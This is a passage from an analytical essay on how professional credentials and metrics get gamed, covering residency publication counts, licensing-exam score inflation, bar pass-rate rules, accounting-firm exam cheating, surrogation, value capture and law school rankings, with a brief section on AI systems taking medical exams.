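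Publication counts rose most in three specialties that were already crowded and became more so. In radiation oncology, which had a place for every applicant, the count fell but stayed high, perhaps because the field attracts many people with PhDs. Vascular surgery became easier to enter, and its count rose only slightly. *From Scores to Scholarship* shows that nearly all of that rise came before 2022, and that the count went from 12.4 to 12.8 in the next two years. In neurology, *Analysis of Neurology Residency Match Outcomes* found no significant change in publications between 2019 and 2024. The loss of the Step 1 score alone therefore does not seem to start a race to publish where competition is mild or easing.

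Paediatrics fits this explanation less well, since its publication count rose by nearly a third even though it had roughly one place for every applicant in 2020 and more places than applicants in 2024. Students may compete for the best-known hospitals even when there are enough places overall, and many probably begin research before they have chosen a specialty. The change to Step 1 probably sped up a rise in publication counts that had already begun in the most crowded specialties, but nobody can say by how much.

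Part of the competition also moved to another exam, Step 2, which tests clinical knowledge and still has a numerical score. *Analyzing Predictors of Interviews Across Surgical and Nonsurgical Specialties* found that Step 2 scores predicted interviews in every specialty it examined, while publications predicted them in only four, including neurosurgery and orthopaedics.

Some students may now be neglecting Step 1. Al-Marrawi and colleagues point out that its pass rate fell from 97% in 2020 to 89% in 2025, and suggest that research may be taking time away from basic science. A simpler explanation is that students who need only a pass have no reason to aim far above the pass mark, and some who aim just above it will fail.

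The fall in other activities is weaker evidence that research displaced them. Between 2020 and 2024, the average number of volunteer experiences students reported fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and the average number of jobs fell from 3.5 to 2.0. Both fell by about 42%, which looks more like a change in how students filled in the form than in how they spent their time.

### The 2027 application form

The AAMC has redesigned the residency application form for students who hope to start in 2027. *What You Need to Know About the 2027 ERAS Application Season* explains that a section called Scholarly Work replaces the Publications section. Applicants can mark up to three entries as "Most Meaningful", group related work and show where they were first author. They can still list as many entries as they like.

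The AAMC says the new section gives a broader view of scholarship and will help programmes understand an applicant's work. Murphy reports that the AAMC also wants applicants to emphasise quality over quantity. At an AAMC webinar, Blythe Jonas, who works on ERAS, said that programmes struggle to understand the interests of applicants who have many publications but no clear focus. Directors often care more about how much an applicant contributed to a project and how well they understand it.

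Some AMA members fear that the form is too narrow. Students can't list opinion articles or policy resolutions under Scholarly Work, though they can mention them elsewhere in the application. Sneha Kapil, a medical student who campaigned on the issue, told Murphy that this could make research count for even more and discourage students from other useful work. In November 2025 the AMA adopted a policy calling on programmes to give fair weight to service, teaching and advocacy. John Andrews, an AMA vice president who once ran a paediatrics programme, warned that students will pursue whatever programmes measure, whether or not it interests them.

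The three highlighted works can reduce the pressure to publish only if directors look at them instead of the full list. Many programmes receive over 100 applications for each place. At ten minutes per paper, reading three papers by each of 100 applicants would take 50 hours per place, while comparing the lengths of their lists takes almost no time. As long as the form shows the whole list, an extra paper can still help an applicant, and the game between Maya and Tom is unchanged. Both *Defusing the Neurosurgery Arms Race* and the Sheriff of Sodium recommend a cap on entries, but the AAMC did not adopt one.

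The NRMP now publishes its figures every year and released the 2026 edition in July, so the first results under the new form could appear in summer 2027. They should be comparable with the 2026 figures if the NRMP keeps its three separate questions. But the AAMC announced the redesign only in October 2025, when the applicants in the 2027 figures had already done much of their research. Those figures will therefore mostly show whether students describe their work differently. It will take a few more years to find out whether they do less of it.

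## Licensing examinations, pass rates and training hours

A licensing exam has some advantages over a list of publications. All candidates answer comparable questions, usually under supervision, and researchers can check later whether high scorers do better work. But an exam can cover only a small part of what a professional needs to know, and candidates, schools and employers can all improve the results without improving the work.

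### How coaching raises a score faster than knowledge

Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, imagines a magazine publisher who wants interns with large vocabularies. The publisher can't test every word an applicant knows, so he tests 40 words of moderate difficulty. Applicants who know more of the 40 probably know more words in general. But if a stranger taught each applicant those 40 words on the way in, nearly everyone would score well, and the best scores would go to those who paid attention to the lesson. The test would no longer represent the applicants' vocabularies, even though there was nothing wrong with the words themselves. Koretz calls this *score inflation*, a rise in scores without a matching rise in knowledge of the whole field.

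Memorising answers from old papers can raise a candidate's score much more than their knowledge. Suppose a profession requires 2,000 equally important facts, and an exam asks about 100 of them. A candidate who knows 1,200, or 60%, should score about 60. If 30 of the questions come from old papers, the candidate can memorise the answers. They already knew about 18, so they learn 12 new facts. Their expected score rises to 72, while their knowledge of the field rises to 60.6%. They would have to learn 240 new facts to reach 72 by studying the whole field.

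Koretz distinguishes two kinds of test preparation that can inflate scores. In *reallocation*, students shift effort towards the topics a test emphasises. They learn those topics, but their scores overstate what they know about the neglected ones. In *coaching*, they practise features of the test itself, such as ruling out wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. A trainee nurse who finds the right dose by rejecting three implausible ones may not be able to calculate it on a ward, where there are no options to choose from. A little coaching can, however, make scores more accurate if it helps candidates with an unfamiliar format.

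### Checking gains against a second test

If students have learned more, they should do better on another test of the same subject. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) applied this idea in a large, poor American school district where people saw the official test as high-stakes. The district had replaced its old test after 1986. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools, with nothing depending on the results. The scores below are in grade levels, so 4.3 is typical of a pupil three months into fourth grade.

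| Mathematics test | Score of the median school |
|---|---|
| Old test in 1986, when it was the official test | 4.25 |
| New test in 1987, its first year | 3.7 |
| New test in 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test in 1990, with no stakes | 3.8 |

On the old test, pupils in 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986, even though the official results had fallen in 1987 and then recovered. The 1990 pupils' results on the old test were also about six months behind their district's result on the new one, after the researchers adjusted for the old test's older national comparison sample.

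Pupils may have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To test this, the researchers gave about 135 pupils another version of the new test, also without stakes, and their scores differed from their official ones by no more than a month. This is evidence against lower effort, but it isn't conclusive, because these pupils had taken the official version a few weeks earlier and the practice could have made up for a loss of effort. Pupils could handle a fresh version of the familiar test but did worse on a different one, which also suggests that teachers weren't just drilling the exact questions.

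The evidence for reading was weaker. Pupils did about four months worse on the old test than their predecessors had in 1986, but in 1990 the typical school scored about the same on both tests.

Later research found the same pattern across the United States, though on a smaller scale. Several studies compare states' own tests, which can have consequences for schools, with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of pupils and has little effect on any school. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* reports considerable score inflation in several states with quite different tests. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) use data from 2009 to 2024 to estimate that state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. They also estimate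 a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between the two sets of trends, so a state whose own scores rose quickly had usually made real progress too.

Some of this gap may not be inflation. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* points out that pupils should improve more on a test that follows their state's curriculum than on a general one. If a state teaches more algebra and tests it, a larger gain on the state's test is what it wanted. Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, re-examines reports of inflated scores from the 1980s and finds no evidence that high stakes caused the inflation. He argues that researchers have overlooked cheating and lax security. But teachers' accounts support Koretz's explanation. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that Kentucky's teachers attributed early gains on a new state test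 much more to familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge.

### Pass rates as a measure of schools

When a regulator judges schools by how many of their graduates pass a licensing exam, the schools have a reason to influence who takes it. The American Bar Association (ABA) accredits law schools in the United States, and most states require lawyers to pass a bar exam. Under the ABA's Standard 316, which took effect in May 2019, at least 75% of a school's graduates from a given year who take a bar exam must pass one within two years (Gregory Murphy, *The Bar Examiner*, 2019).

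Suppose 100 of a school's graduates sit the exam and 70 pass. The school could reach 75% in at least three ways.

| What the school does | Graduates who sit | Graduates who pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no change | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Teaches better, so that five more pass | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Rejects 20 weak applicants, half of whom would have passed | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Persuades seven graduates who would have failed never to sit | 93 | 70 | 75% |

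Only better teaching produces more lawyers. Stricter admissions shut out ten people who could have had a legal career, though they also spare ten others the cost of a degree that would not have led to a licence. Keeping people away from the exam improves only the pass rate, and it may exclude someone who would have passed when the school expected them to fail.

Standard 316 makes this last method possible because it counts only graduates who take the exam. A graduate who fails once and gives up still counts against the school, so the school gains only if that person never takes it. Advising someone to study for another six months first is different, since a later pass within two years helps both the graduate and the school. A school can also dismiss weak students before they graduate. Above the Law reports that the proposals for the new standard came with a limit on attrition, which would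 have made such dismissals harder. The standard's wording shows what schools could gain, but not how many have kept students away from the exam.

The previous rule was so lenient that students could learn little about a school from its compliance. According to Above the Law, a school could comply if 75% of its graduates eventually passed, or if its first-time pass rate was no more than 15 points below the average for accredited schools in the same state. Either condition had to hold in only three of five years. ABA Journal (2020) repeats a saying that no school had ever broken the rule. But the comparison within a state had the merit of allowing for harder exams in some states than in others, whereas the new rule sets 75% everywhere.

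Ten schools soon received public notices that they had not met the standard. ABA Journal reports that they included two historically black public institutions and two of Puerto Rico's three law schools. Such schools were likely to cite their missions in their defence, such as bringing more people of colour into the profession. A school that admits students whom others reject may teach them very well and still have a low pass rate. To judge its teaching, the ABA would have to compare its graduates with similar students elsewhere.

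Low pass rates can also be a warning to applicants. Cooley Law School in Michigan had rates of 66% in 2020 and 62% in 2021, according to Tipping the Scales' *ABA Data Highlights Law Schools Below Bar Passage Standards*, and in 2022 it received extra time to improve. FindLaw notes that the school had long been an outlier while other schools steadily improved. In 2025 the ABA's council decided that Cooley's failure to meet the standard was serious enough to raise concerns about the education it provided. TaxProf Blog quotes the council's order for the dean to appear in February 2026 and show why the school should keep its accreditation.

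### Training hours and the EY case

Professionals usually have to keep learning to renew their licences, and boards commonly measure this learning in hours. Hours are easy to record, but someone can spend them answering email while a training video plays. Many courses therefore end with a test, but the test is also a proxy that professionals can game.

*In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes cheating on tests at EY, one of the world's largest accounting firms. American accountants must pass tests to get credit for their courses. From 2012 to 2015, more than 200 of EY's audit staff exploited a software flaw that let them pass with as few as one correct answer. EY disciplined them and added warnings to its tests. But between 2017 and 2021, 49 audit staff sent or received answer keys to the ethics exams that most states require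 for a licence, and hundreds more cheated on continuing education courses, including some on ethics and one on judging whether a client's accounts were fair.

Many of those who cheated knew they were breaking the firm's rules. They blamed their workload or said they had failed the test several times. The first reason fits the multitask model, since time spent on a course is time away from clients. The second is more worrying, because their failures correctly showed that they didn't know the material, and they used the answer key to hide it.

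Warnings alone did little to stop the cheating. In June 2019 the SEC fined KPMG, another large accounting firm, $50 million for misconduct that included cheating on internal training exams. EY's US chair wrote to all staff about the case two days later, but 91 audit staff requested, used or shared answer keys afterwards. The true number may be higher, because EY had added no new controls to detect cheating. EY also failed to tell the SEC about a new report of cheating when the agency asked. It later admitted the facts and agreed to pay $100 million, according to the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022).

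The SEC did not measure whether the people who cheated did worse audits. Some may have known the material, as their passing scores implied, and cheated to save an hour. But a client or investor couldn't tell them apart from colleagues who needed the answers.

### What a diploma adds to an exam

In the United States, nurses need a diploma from an approved course and must pass a national exam, the NCLEX. In January 2023, federal officials announced that people connected with several Florida nursing schools had sold false diplomas. Fortune (2023) reports that about 7,600 people paid a total of $114 million for them between 2016 and 2021. According to the Department of Justice, buyers used the diplomas to qualify for the exam, and those who passed could then get licences and jobs.

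About 2,400 of the buyers, or 32%, passed the exam, according to Fortune. Becker's Hospital Review gives another official figure of about 2,800, or 37%. Most of those who passed did so in New York, which Atlanta Black Star attributes to a law that lets candidates retake the exam as often as they like. Retakes give weak candidates more chances to pass by luck. If a candidate has a 20% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten.

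Passing the exam shows that someone could answer enough of the questions, and a genuine diploma shows that they also spent time caring for patients while an experienced nurse watched and corrected them. A written exam can test whether a nurse knows when to call a doctor, but it can't show whether they will notice that a quiet patient is getting worse. Regulators can leave such skills out of the exam because they expect the course to cover them.

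Investigators had not found that any of the buyers harmed patients, but this does not show that the course is unnecessary. Harm by one nurse is hard to trace in a busy hospital, and some buyers may already have had experience in health care. A better test would compare the errors of buyers who passed with those of ordinary nurses on similar wards. Nursing boards acted without this evidence. Morgan Lewis (2023), a law firm, reports that Maryland had suspended or revoked at least 45 licences and that some of the students were victims of the scheme.

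### Exam scores and patients' survival

Several studies have compared doctors' exam scores with their patients' outcomes. Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, studied doctors in Pennsylvania who had trained abroad and were treating heart attacks or heart failure. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, used later data from the same state on five common conditions, and included doctors trained in the US as well as abroad. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied newly trained hospital doctors across the country and their scores on a specialist exam set by the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM).

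| Study | Doctors | Patients or hospital stays | Scores compared | Difference in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norcini and colleagues | 2,525 | 60,958 stays | One standard deviation higher on Step 2 | 4% lower in hospital |
| Abulela and colleagues | 1,744 | 150,907 patients | One standard deviation higher on Steps 1 to 3 combined | 6% lower odds in hospital |
| Gray and colleagues | 6,898 | 455,120 stays | Top quarter against bottom quarter | 8% lower within seven days |

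These percentages are relative. In Gray and colleagues' study, 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so an 8% difference is about three deaths per 1,000 stays. That is a small change in risk for one patient but many lives across a health system. The relative difference shrank to 3.5% after 30 days. Abulela and colleagues attribute about 5% of the variation in mortality to differences between doctors and 12% to differences between hospitals, so a patient's choice of hospital may matter more than the doctor's score.

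All three studies are observational, and high scorers might work in better hospitals or treat healthier patients. Gray and colleagues accounted for hospital differences by comparing doctors within the same hospital, and all three teams adjusted for how ill patients were, as far as their data allowed. The studies also leave out people who never got a licence, which probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is, as Abulela and colleagues point out.

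The organisations that set the exams also have an interest in the results. Gray works for ABIM, and the National Board of Medical Examiners, which holds the licensing exam's data, conducted Abulela and colleagues' study. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) quotes a co-author as saying that the exams measure knowledge that "directly translates into improved outcomes", a causal claim that an observational study cannot establish. A physician objects in Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* that there is no good evidence that ABIM's continuing education improves care. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* covers different exams and a different outcome, linking low scores on two British postgraduate exams to later disciplinary action.

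An exam score is useful to a licensing board if it predicts which doctors are dangerous, even if raising a doctor's score wouldn't improve their care. But making candidates study more helps patients only if the extra knowledge improves care, just as with requiring nurses to attend conferences. None of the three studies tested whether the pass mark is set at the right level.

Still, the evidence for these exams is much stronger than the evidence for publication counts. Scores predicted patients' survival even though candidates had strong reasons to prepare for the exams. Coaching may have raised most scores by a similar amount, which would leave the ranking largely intact. Gray and colleagues also found no relationship between any of the outcomes and the ratings that supervisors gave doctors at the end of their training, so exam scores were a better guide to which new doctors' patients were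 likely to survive.

### AI and professional exams

An AI system's score on a medical licensing exam doesn't support all the conclusions that people draw from a doctor's score. Doctors learn skills that the exam doesn't cover in the same years of training, so their scores are informative about those skills too. An AI system hasn't had that training, so it may answer a question about chest pain perfectly and still miss a detail that a patient mentions in passing. Some of the exam questions may also have been in its training data, like the 40 words that applicants learned on their way to the test. The mortality studies covered only licensed doctors, so they can't show how patients would fare with an AI system that has the same score. The system might do better than many doctors, but finding out requires evidence from its work with patients.

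AI also changes what an unsupervised test shows about the person taking it. An EY auditor who wanted to cheat needed an answer key, usually from a colleague. In June 2019 the firm learned of one case because the person who received the answers told a manager. Someone who copies a question into a chatbot needs no accomplice, so nobody else is there to report it. Changing the questions for each candidate makes an answer key useless, but a chatbot can still answer them.

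Open-book tests raise a harder problem because looking things up is part of the exercise. Since 2022, ABIM has let doctors renew their certification by answering up to 30 questions every three months, using reference material. ABIM (2025) reports that patients of the top-scoring quarter of doctors were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of the bottom quarter, or about four fewer deaths per 1,000 hospital stays. The scores came from 2022 and 2023, but the hospital stays came from the two years before each doctor joined, so the result supports the score as a sign of good care but can't show that taking part improved care.

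That relationship may not hold for scores earned with a capable AI model. If weaker doctors copy the model's answers, their scores will rise the most, and the gap between the top and bottom quarters will be a weaker measure of the doctors' own ability. But if doctors consult the same model on the ward, an assisted score may be a fair guide to much of their work. It would mislead a hospital mainly about what they can do without the model, for example in an emergency when there is no time to consult it.

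## How a measure comes to replace the goal in people's minds

An archivist who runs a script overnight to raise the count of updated records, knowing that the script does nothing for readers, is gaming the measure. A colleague who has worked under the same count for ten years may believe that a year with many updates was a good year for the archive. That colleague is surrogating, which means treating the measure as the goal.

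While the number of catalogue updates affects promotion, an archivist who games the count and one who surrogates, meaning that they have come to treat the count as the goal, may do exactly the same work. If the committee announces that it will ignore updates from now on, the gamer stops running scripts, and someone who had merely moved honest hours from readers to the catalogue moves them back. The archivist who surrogates carries on as before, and may think the committee has stopped caring about quality.

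### Experiments on surrogation

Accounting researchers study surrogation because firms turn their strategies into numbers. A firm that wants satisfied customers might survey them and pay managers by the average score. A manager who surrogates, treating the score as the goal, will be pleased with a higher score even if staff got it by begging customers for top marks.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, coined the term *surrogation* and tested the idea in two experiments. People were more likely to surrogate when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. The researchers explain this by *attribute substitution*, a mental shortcut in which people answer an easy question in place of a hard one. For example, someone asked whether customers are satisfied may instead answer with the survey score, which is easier to determine. The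 shortcut probably works less well when a second measure, such as the number of returning customers, disagrees with the first.

Experiments cannot easily separate surrogation from a simple wish for money. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to imagine that they managed a city's water treatment plant and to choose one of nine ways to cut costs. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range, but they could lower its quality, which might harm people who were very old, very young or ill. Half of the workers earned a fixed $5, and the other half earned 20% of what the plant saved. Akinyele numbered the options and counted a higher number as more surrogation. The average choice was 4.6 with fixed pay and 7.0 with the bonus.

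But a participant who understood the risk to the water and wanted a larger payment would also have chosen a high number. A better test would be to remove the bonus and see whether the same people still chose high numbers. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, the tendency persisted without the incentive, and even when participants had to give up money to maximise the measure. This is much stronger evidence that the measure had replaced the strategy in their thinking.

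Akinyele also told half of the participants that the city council was rigid and the rest that it was flexible, expecting more surrogation under the rigid council. The averages were 6.0 and 5.6, a difference that could easily be chance. With only 40 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a real difference of a whole step.

Taking part in a decision about strategy seems to reduce surrogation only if people help to make the choice. Choi, Hecht and Tayler's next paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), found that people who had helped to select a strategy surrogated less, but that deliberating about it without selecting it did not have the same effect.

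Gaming a measure may also lead to surrogation. Jeremiah Bentley found in 2019 that people whose pay depended on one measure distorted their decisions to raise it, and that this distortion partly explained why they came to believe more strongly that the measure drove the real outcome. They may have changed their beliefs to avoid the discomfort of acting against their own judgement. Those who could explain their decisions in writing distorted them less and surrogated less. An archivist who spends a year on pointless batch edits to win promotion has a similar reason to decide that the edits were useful.

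Later work by Paul Black and colleagues suggests that people can start treating a measure as the goal just because somebody reports it to them, even when it has no effect on their pay. Brain scans may help to explain this. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that people's brain activity was more like the activity for concrete words when they read about measures, and more like the activity for abstract words when they read about strategies. So a measure may be easier to hold in mind than a strategy, though the scans don't show that people who find it easier also forget the strategy.

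None of these experiments reproduces a professional career. An online worker has no attachment to an imaginary city's water, while a nurse has spent years learning what good care looks like, which may protect her from mistaking the measure for the goal. But she also works under her hospital's performance figures for far longer than any experiment lasts.

### Value capture

A manager who surrogates is mistaken about what a number means. A person can also stop wanting the original goal, and then there is no mistake to correct. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) uses the title term for both kinds of change. Value capture happens when a person has rich or subtle values, or is still working them out, and a simplified version from their surroundings, usually a number, comes to dominate their decisions without the person adapting it. Nguyen's opening example is a couple on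 holiday who wouldn't go to the opera with their friends because it would leave them short of their daily step count.

In wholesale capture, people would describe their values differently. Someone who entered a profession for the joy of it might now say that they are in it for the money. In what Nguyen calls *application capture*, the description stays the same. An academic still claims to care about truth and understanding, but judges each paper's success by its citations. To detect this, a survey would have to ask academics to judge particular pieces of work, not just to say what they value.

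Nguyen does not count every use of a proxy as capture. A person can follow a step count for three months, ask whether they feel any healthier, and drop it if they don't. An applicant who wants to work on immigration reform can weigh a law school's rank against what it teaches. Both still decide by the richer value. Nguyen adds that many people start this way and later find they have forgotten what the number was for.

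Nguyen uses himself as an example. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes him as saying that he entered philosophy to think about the meaning of life, learned in graduate school how philosophers rank journals and departments, and ended up writing philosophy that bored him to climb the ranking. This is one person's memory, and he may have found the technical work dull for other reasons. But a career in law or business would have paid better, so money alone doesn't explain why he continued.

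Nguyen argues that this harms people because they lose the chance to adjust their values to fit their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs and enjoyed them. Other climbers do well with the scale, but a person who treats it as the whole point of climbing never finds out whether it suits them.

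Nguyen thinks a better metric is unlikely to work for values, because institutions need numbers that mean the same thing everywhere. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in *hides*, each enough to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground, so only local people could say how big it was. A distant official can administer acres much more easily, but ten acres may feed one family well and leave another hungry. Like acres, record updates are easy for a head office to add up across twenty archives, because the count leaves out what each archive needs.

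### Why clear scores attract

Nobody has to adopt an employer's metric as a personal value. A professor could report citation counts to the dean and otherwise ignore them. Nguyen gives several reasons why people come to value the metric themselves.

People tend to trust numbers, partly because numbers are easy to take in. Psychologists have found that people are more willing to believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in a more legible font. Nguyen suggests that the same effect gives a school's ranking an advantage over a vague sense that the school would be a good fit. The psychological findings are well established, but applying them to professional metrics is his own proposal.

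A standard score also makes it easy for people to justify themselves. A researcher can tell a stranger in one sentence that a paper appeared in a top journal, while explaining why the paper matters might take an hour and require a listener who knows the field. Scores are also enjoyable for the same reason games are. Players always know what they are trying to do and how well they are doing it, while doctors, teachers and archivists rarely do.

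If Nguyen is right, a score can attract people even when nothing depends on it. He cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's account of the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind it called the ranking a gross oversimplification in a long report. Governments largely ignored the report and tried to improve their rank, although the UN offered no reward for doing so. They may still have expected other benefits, such as praise from voters or foreign investors, so the case doesn't fully separate capture from ordinary incentives.

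### Whether measures can teach newcomers what good work is

Beginners rarely know what good work looks like, and a simple target can help them find out. brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026) quotes a passage from Nguyen's book *The Score* about how trying to catch fish teaches fly-fishing anglers where to look on a river. In time they notice other things too, such as mayflies that first hatch around the time the hummingbirds appear. Similarly, a trainee archivist who has to write five finding aids a month must open a lot of boxes, and may learn things from them that a manual could not explain.

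An older argument supports accepting other people's standards at the start. Club Troppo's *Alasdair MacIntyre on how ethically lost we are* (2024) quotes MacIntyre, a philosopher who held that people can learn what counts as excellence in an activity, be it geometry, furniture making or playing in a string quartet, only by taking part in it. A novice who chose their own standards from the first day would have no basis for the choice.

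Nguyen accepts this. A friend taught him to love jazz by telling him what to listen for, but he suspects she would have been disappointed if his taste still matched hers exactly ten years later. Professional measures make it harder to develop independent judgment in this way. A good teacher changes the advice as the pupil improves, and the pupil can eventually ignore it. But a promotion threshold is the same for beginners and experts, and a candidate who has outgrown it still has to meet it.

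Ridge (2021) argues in *The Value of Value Capture* that a simplified value sometimes serves a person better than an accurate one. Suppose someone with a history of binge drinking would ideally have an occasional glass of wine. Each glass is pleasant enough to seem worth its tiny risk, but many such decisions could end in alcoholism. This person is better off believing, falsely, that even one drink would be a disaster, and an app that counts sober days may help sustain that belief.

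The argument also applies to professional work. A nurse who weighed the benefit of washing her hands before each patient might reasonably skip it now and then, but over a year the skipped washes could cause an infection, so she would do better to treat washing as an absolute rule. A measure less closely tied to patients' health would not deserve such strict adherence. Ridge also expects such schemes to work better outside the workplace, where people adopt them freely to motivate themselves.

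### Law schools and their rank

The best-documented case of a measure taking over a profession's training is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine U.S. News & World Report. According to Nguyen's summary of research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, applicants used to compare schools by reading about them, visiting and talking to people. The schools also had different missions, such as training corporate lawyers or serving poor communities nearby. After the rankings appeared, most applicants in the online discussions the sociologists studied mainly wanted to get into the highest-ranked school they could.

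*Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes how universities react to a change in rank with anything from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings, even though most educators dislike the ranking methods. Espeland and Sauder interviewed more than 200 admissions officers, deans and others for their later book, *Engines of Anxiety*. Higher Ed Dive reports that applicants' scores on the law school admission test (LSAT) made up 12.5% of a school's rank and also influenced the 25% that came from other academics' opinions. Schools therefore favoured high scorers over applicants with other strengths. They gave more scholarships to people who didn't need the money and enrolled fewer black and Latino students.

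Graduates' employment also counted, so careers offices had a reason to find out whether every graduate had a job. The Russell Sage Foundation reports that many schools moved resources from advising students and building contacts with employers to tracking graduates' employment. This is the diversion of effort the multitask model predicts, at the scale of an institution. Telephoning last year's graduates raises the reported employment rate without helping anyone find work.

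The deans do not seem to have confused rank with quality. Above the Law's *The real reason law school deans want al-Qaeda to attack U.S. News* (2016) reports that one of them compared the rankings to a cockroach infestation, and quotes Espeland and Sauder's explanation that deans had lost their jobs over poor results. Nguyen accordingly attributes the schools' behaviour to perverse incentives and reserves "value capture" for the applicants. Even for applicants, the evidence is less clear than he suggests, because employers care about rank too, so an applicant who wants a good job has a sound reason to follow the rankings. To identify capture, researchers would need to find applicants who prefer the higher-ranked school even when a lower-ranked one suits them better and offers the same career prospects.

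A ranking can also create the differences it reports. Suppose two law schools are equally good, but an error in one year's data gives the first a lead of 10 points. Applicants with high test scores enrol there because of the ranking, and academics who know little about either school remember the ranking when the magazine asks for their opinion. If these reactions carry 60% of each year's lead into the next, the lead falls to 6 points in the second year and 1.3 in the fifth. If they carry over 90%, it is still 6.6 points in the fifth year. A lasting quirk in the formula has a larger effect. If it favours the first school by 2 points every year, the lead eventually reaches 5 points with 60% carried over and 20 points with 90%.

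By then the first school does have students with higher scores, so anyone who checks those scores will conclude that the ranking was right all along. Data on American law schools from 1996 to 2003 fit this account. A school's rank significantly affected where students applied and whom schools admitted, and there was evidence of a self-fulfilling prophecy for some schools.

In November 2022, Yale and Harvard law schools announced that they would stop supplying data to U.S. News, and many other schools followed. The magazine continued to rank them using public information. It also changed its formula to give less weight to reputation and admission scores and more to graduates' jobs and bar results, which gives schools another reason to care who sits the bar exam. The withdrawals support the view that deans had never mistaken rank for quality, though leaving was easier for Yale and Harvard than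 for schools that applicants might not otherwise have heard of. Applicants can still consult the list, so if they have adopted its ranking as their own standard of a good school, the withdrawals do little to change that.

### How one generation passes a measure on to the next

People who do well on a measure often go on to judge others. Members of Italy's accreditation committees, for example, had to pass citation thresholds themselves. If these evaluators have come to believe in the measure, they may teach it to their students and apply it to candidates even where no rule requires it.

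Interviews give some support to the first part of this account. For *Performance metrics don't just measure academic culture*, Shehata (2026) interviewed 52 academics at 18 British business schools. Anxiety was the most prominent emotion they associated with performance measures, often because they didn't know how much would be good enough. But those who coped well with the measures, many of them established academics, could take considerable pride in their publications and citations. Those who struggled included some early-career academics.

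That pride does not prove that the successful academics have surrogated. They may value their papers for good reasons and see the count as a pleasant confirmation. They also have an interest in defending a measure that makes them look good. Interviews at one point in time can't show whether the measures changed people or people who disliked the measures had already left.

Suppose 30% of junior archivists believe that updating records is the main point of the job. Because they make more updates, they are twice as likely as the others to be promoted. Of the first group promoted, 46% hold this belief, although nobody has changed their mind. How common the belief becomes after that depends on how many new recruits adopt the outlook of the senior staff who train them, assuming that 30% of the other recruits hold it, as among the original juniors.

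| Recruits who adopt their seniors' outlook | Believers in the first group promoted | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Half | 46% | 55% | 60% |
| All | 46% | 63% | 77% |

A promotion rule that favours believers in the measure is enough to raise their share, but only once. When training is added, the share keeps growing for some time, and if every recruit adopts their seniors' outlook, the believers eventually take over completely. Neither Nguyen's recollections nor Shehata's interviews can show how often recruits adopt that outlook, so the idea that whole professions drift in this way remains largely conjecture.

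Researchers could test whether a measure has replaced the goal in people's minds by studying a profession that dropped the measure. They could give the same anonymous files to two otherwise similar groups of senior staff, one promoted under the old rule and the other after it ended, and tell both that the old count no longer matters. If the first group still preferred candidates with high counts more than the second did, the measure would still be affecting their judgment after the rule had ended. The researchers could then check whether the people each group had trained shared its preferences.

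## Ways to design credentials that are harder to game

The right remedy depends on how the measure fails. If luck decides who ranks first, a committee needs more evidence about each candidate, and an audit won't help because nobody cheated. If candidates run scripts overnight, an audit may help a lot. If honest archivists have stopped answering readers' letters, the committee has to reward answering them or put less weight on catalogue updates.

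### Manheim's options

Manheim lists several ways to make a metric less harmful and weighs their costs. They are reasoned proposals, mostly without trials behind them.

| Option | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use several measures | Effort diversion, surrogation | More data to collect, and more measures to protect from gaming |
| Keep the measure secret | Gaming | Candidates can't tell whether the committee treated them fairly |
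| Choose the measure at random | Gaming, effort diversion | Luck affects who does well |
| Fix the criteria after the work | Gaming | The committee can choose criteria that suit a favourite |
| Set a pass mark and ignore higher scores | Extreme scores, arms races | Nobody has a reason to do better than the mark |

Adding measures helps most when people are neglecting uncounted work. If a school's score covers only reading and arithmetic, adding even a rough measure of science and art reduces the pressure to drop them. But new measures do little good if people can game them all in the same way. If pupils are cheating on tests, testing more subjects just takes up lesson time.

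Secrecy works well for exam questions, because candidates know what subject to study but not which questions will come up. It works less well for a promotion rule that a committee uses every year, since people can infer the rule from who gets promoted. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add that secrecy creates inequality between insiders who know how the system works and outsiders who don't. For example, an archivist who talks to members of last year's committee would have an advantage that rivals might never discover.

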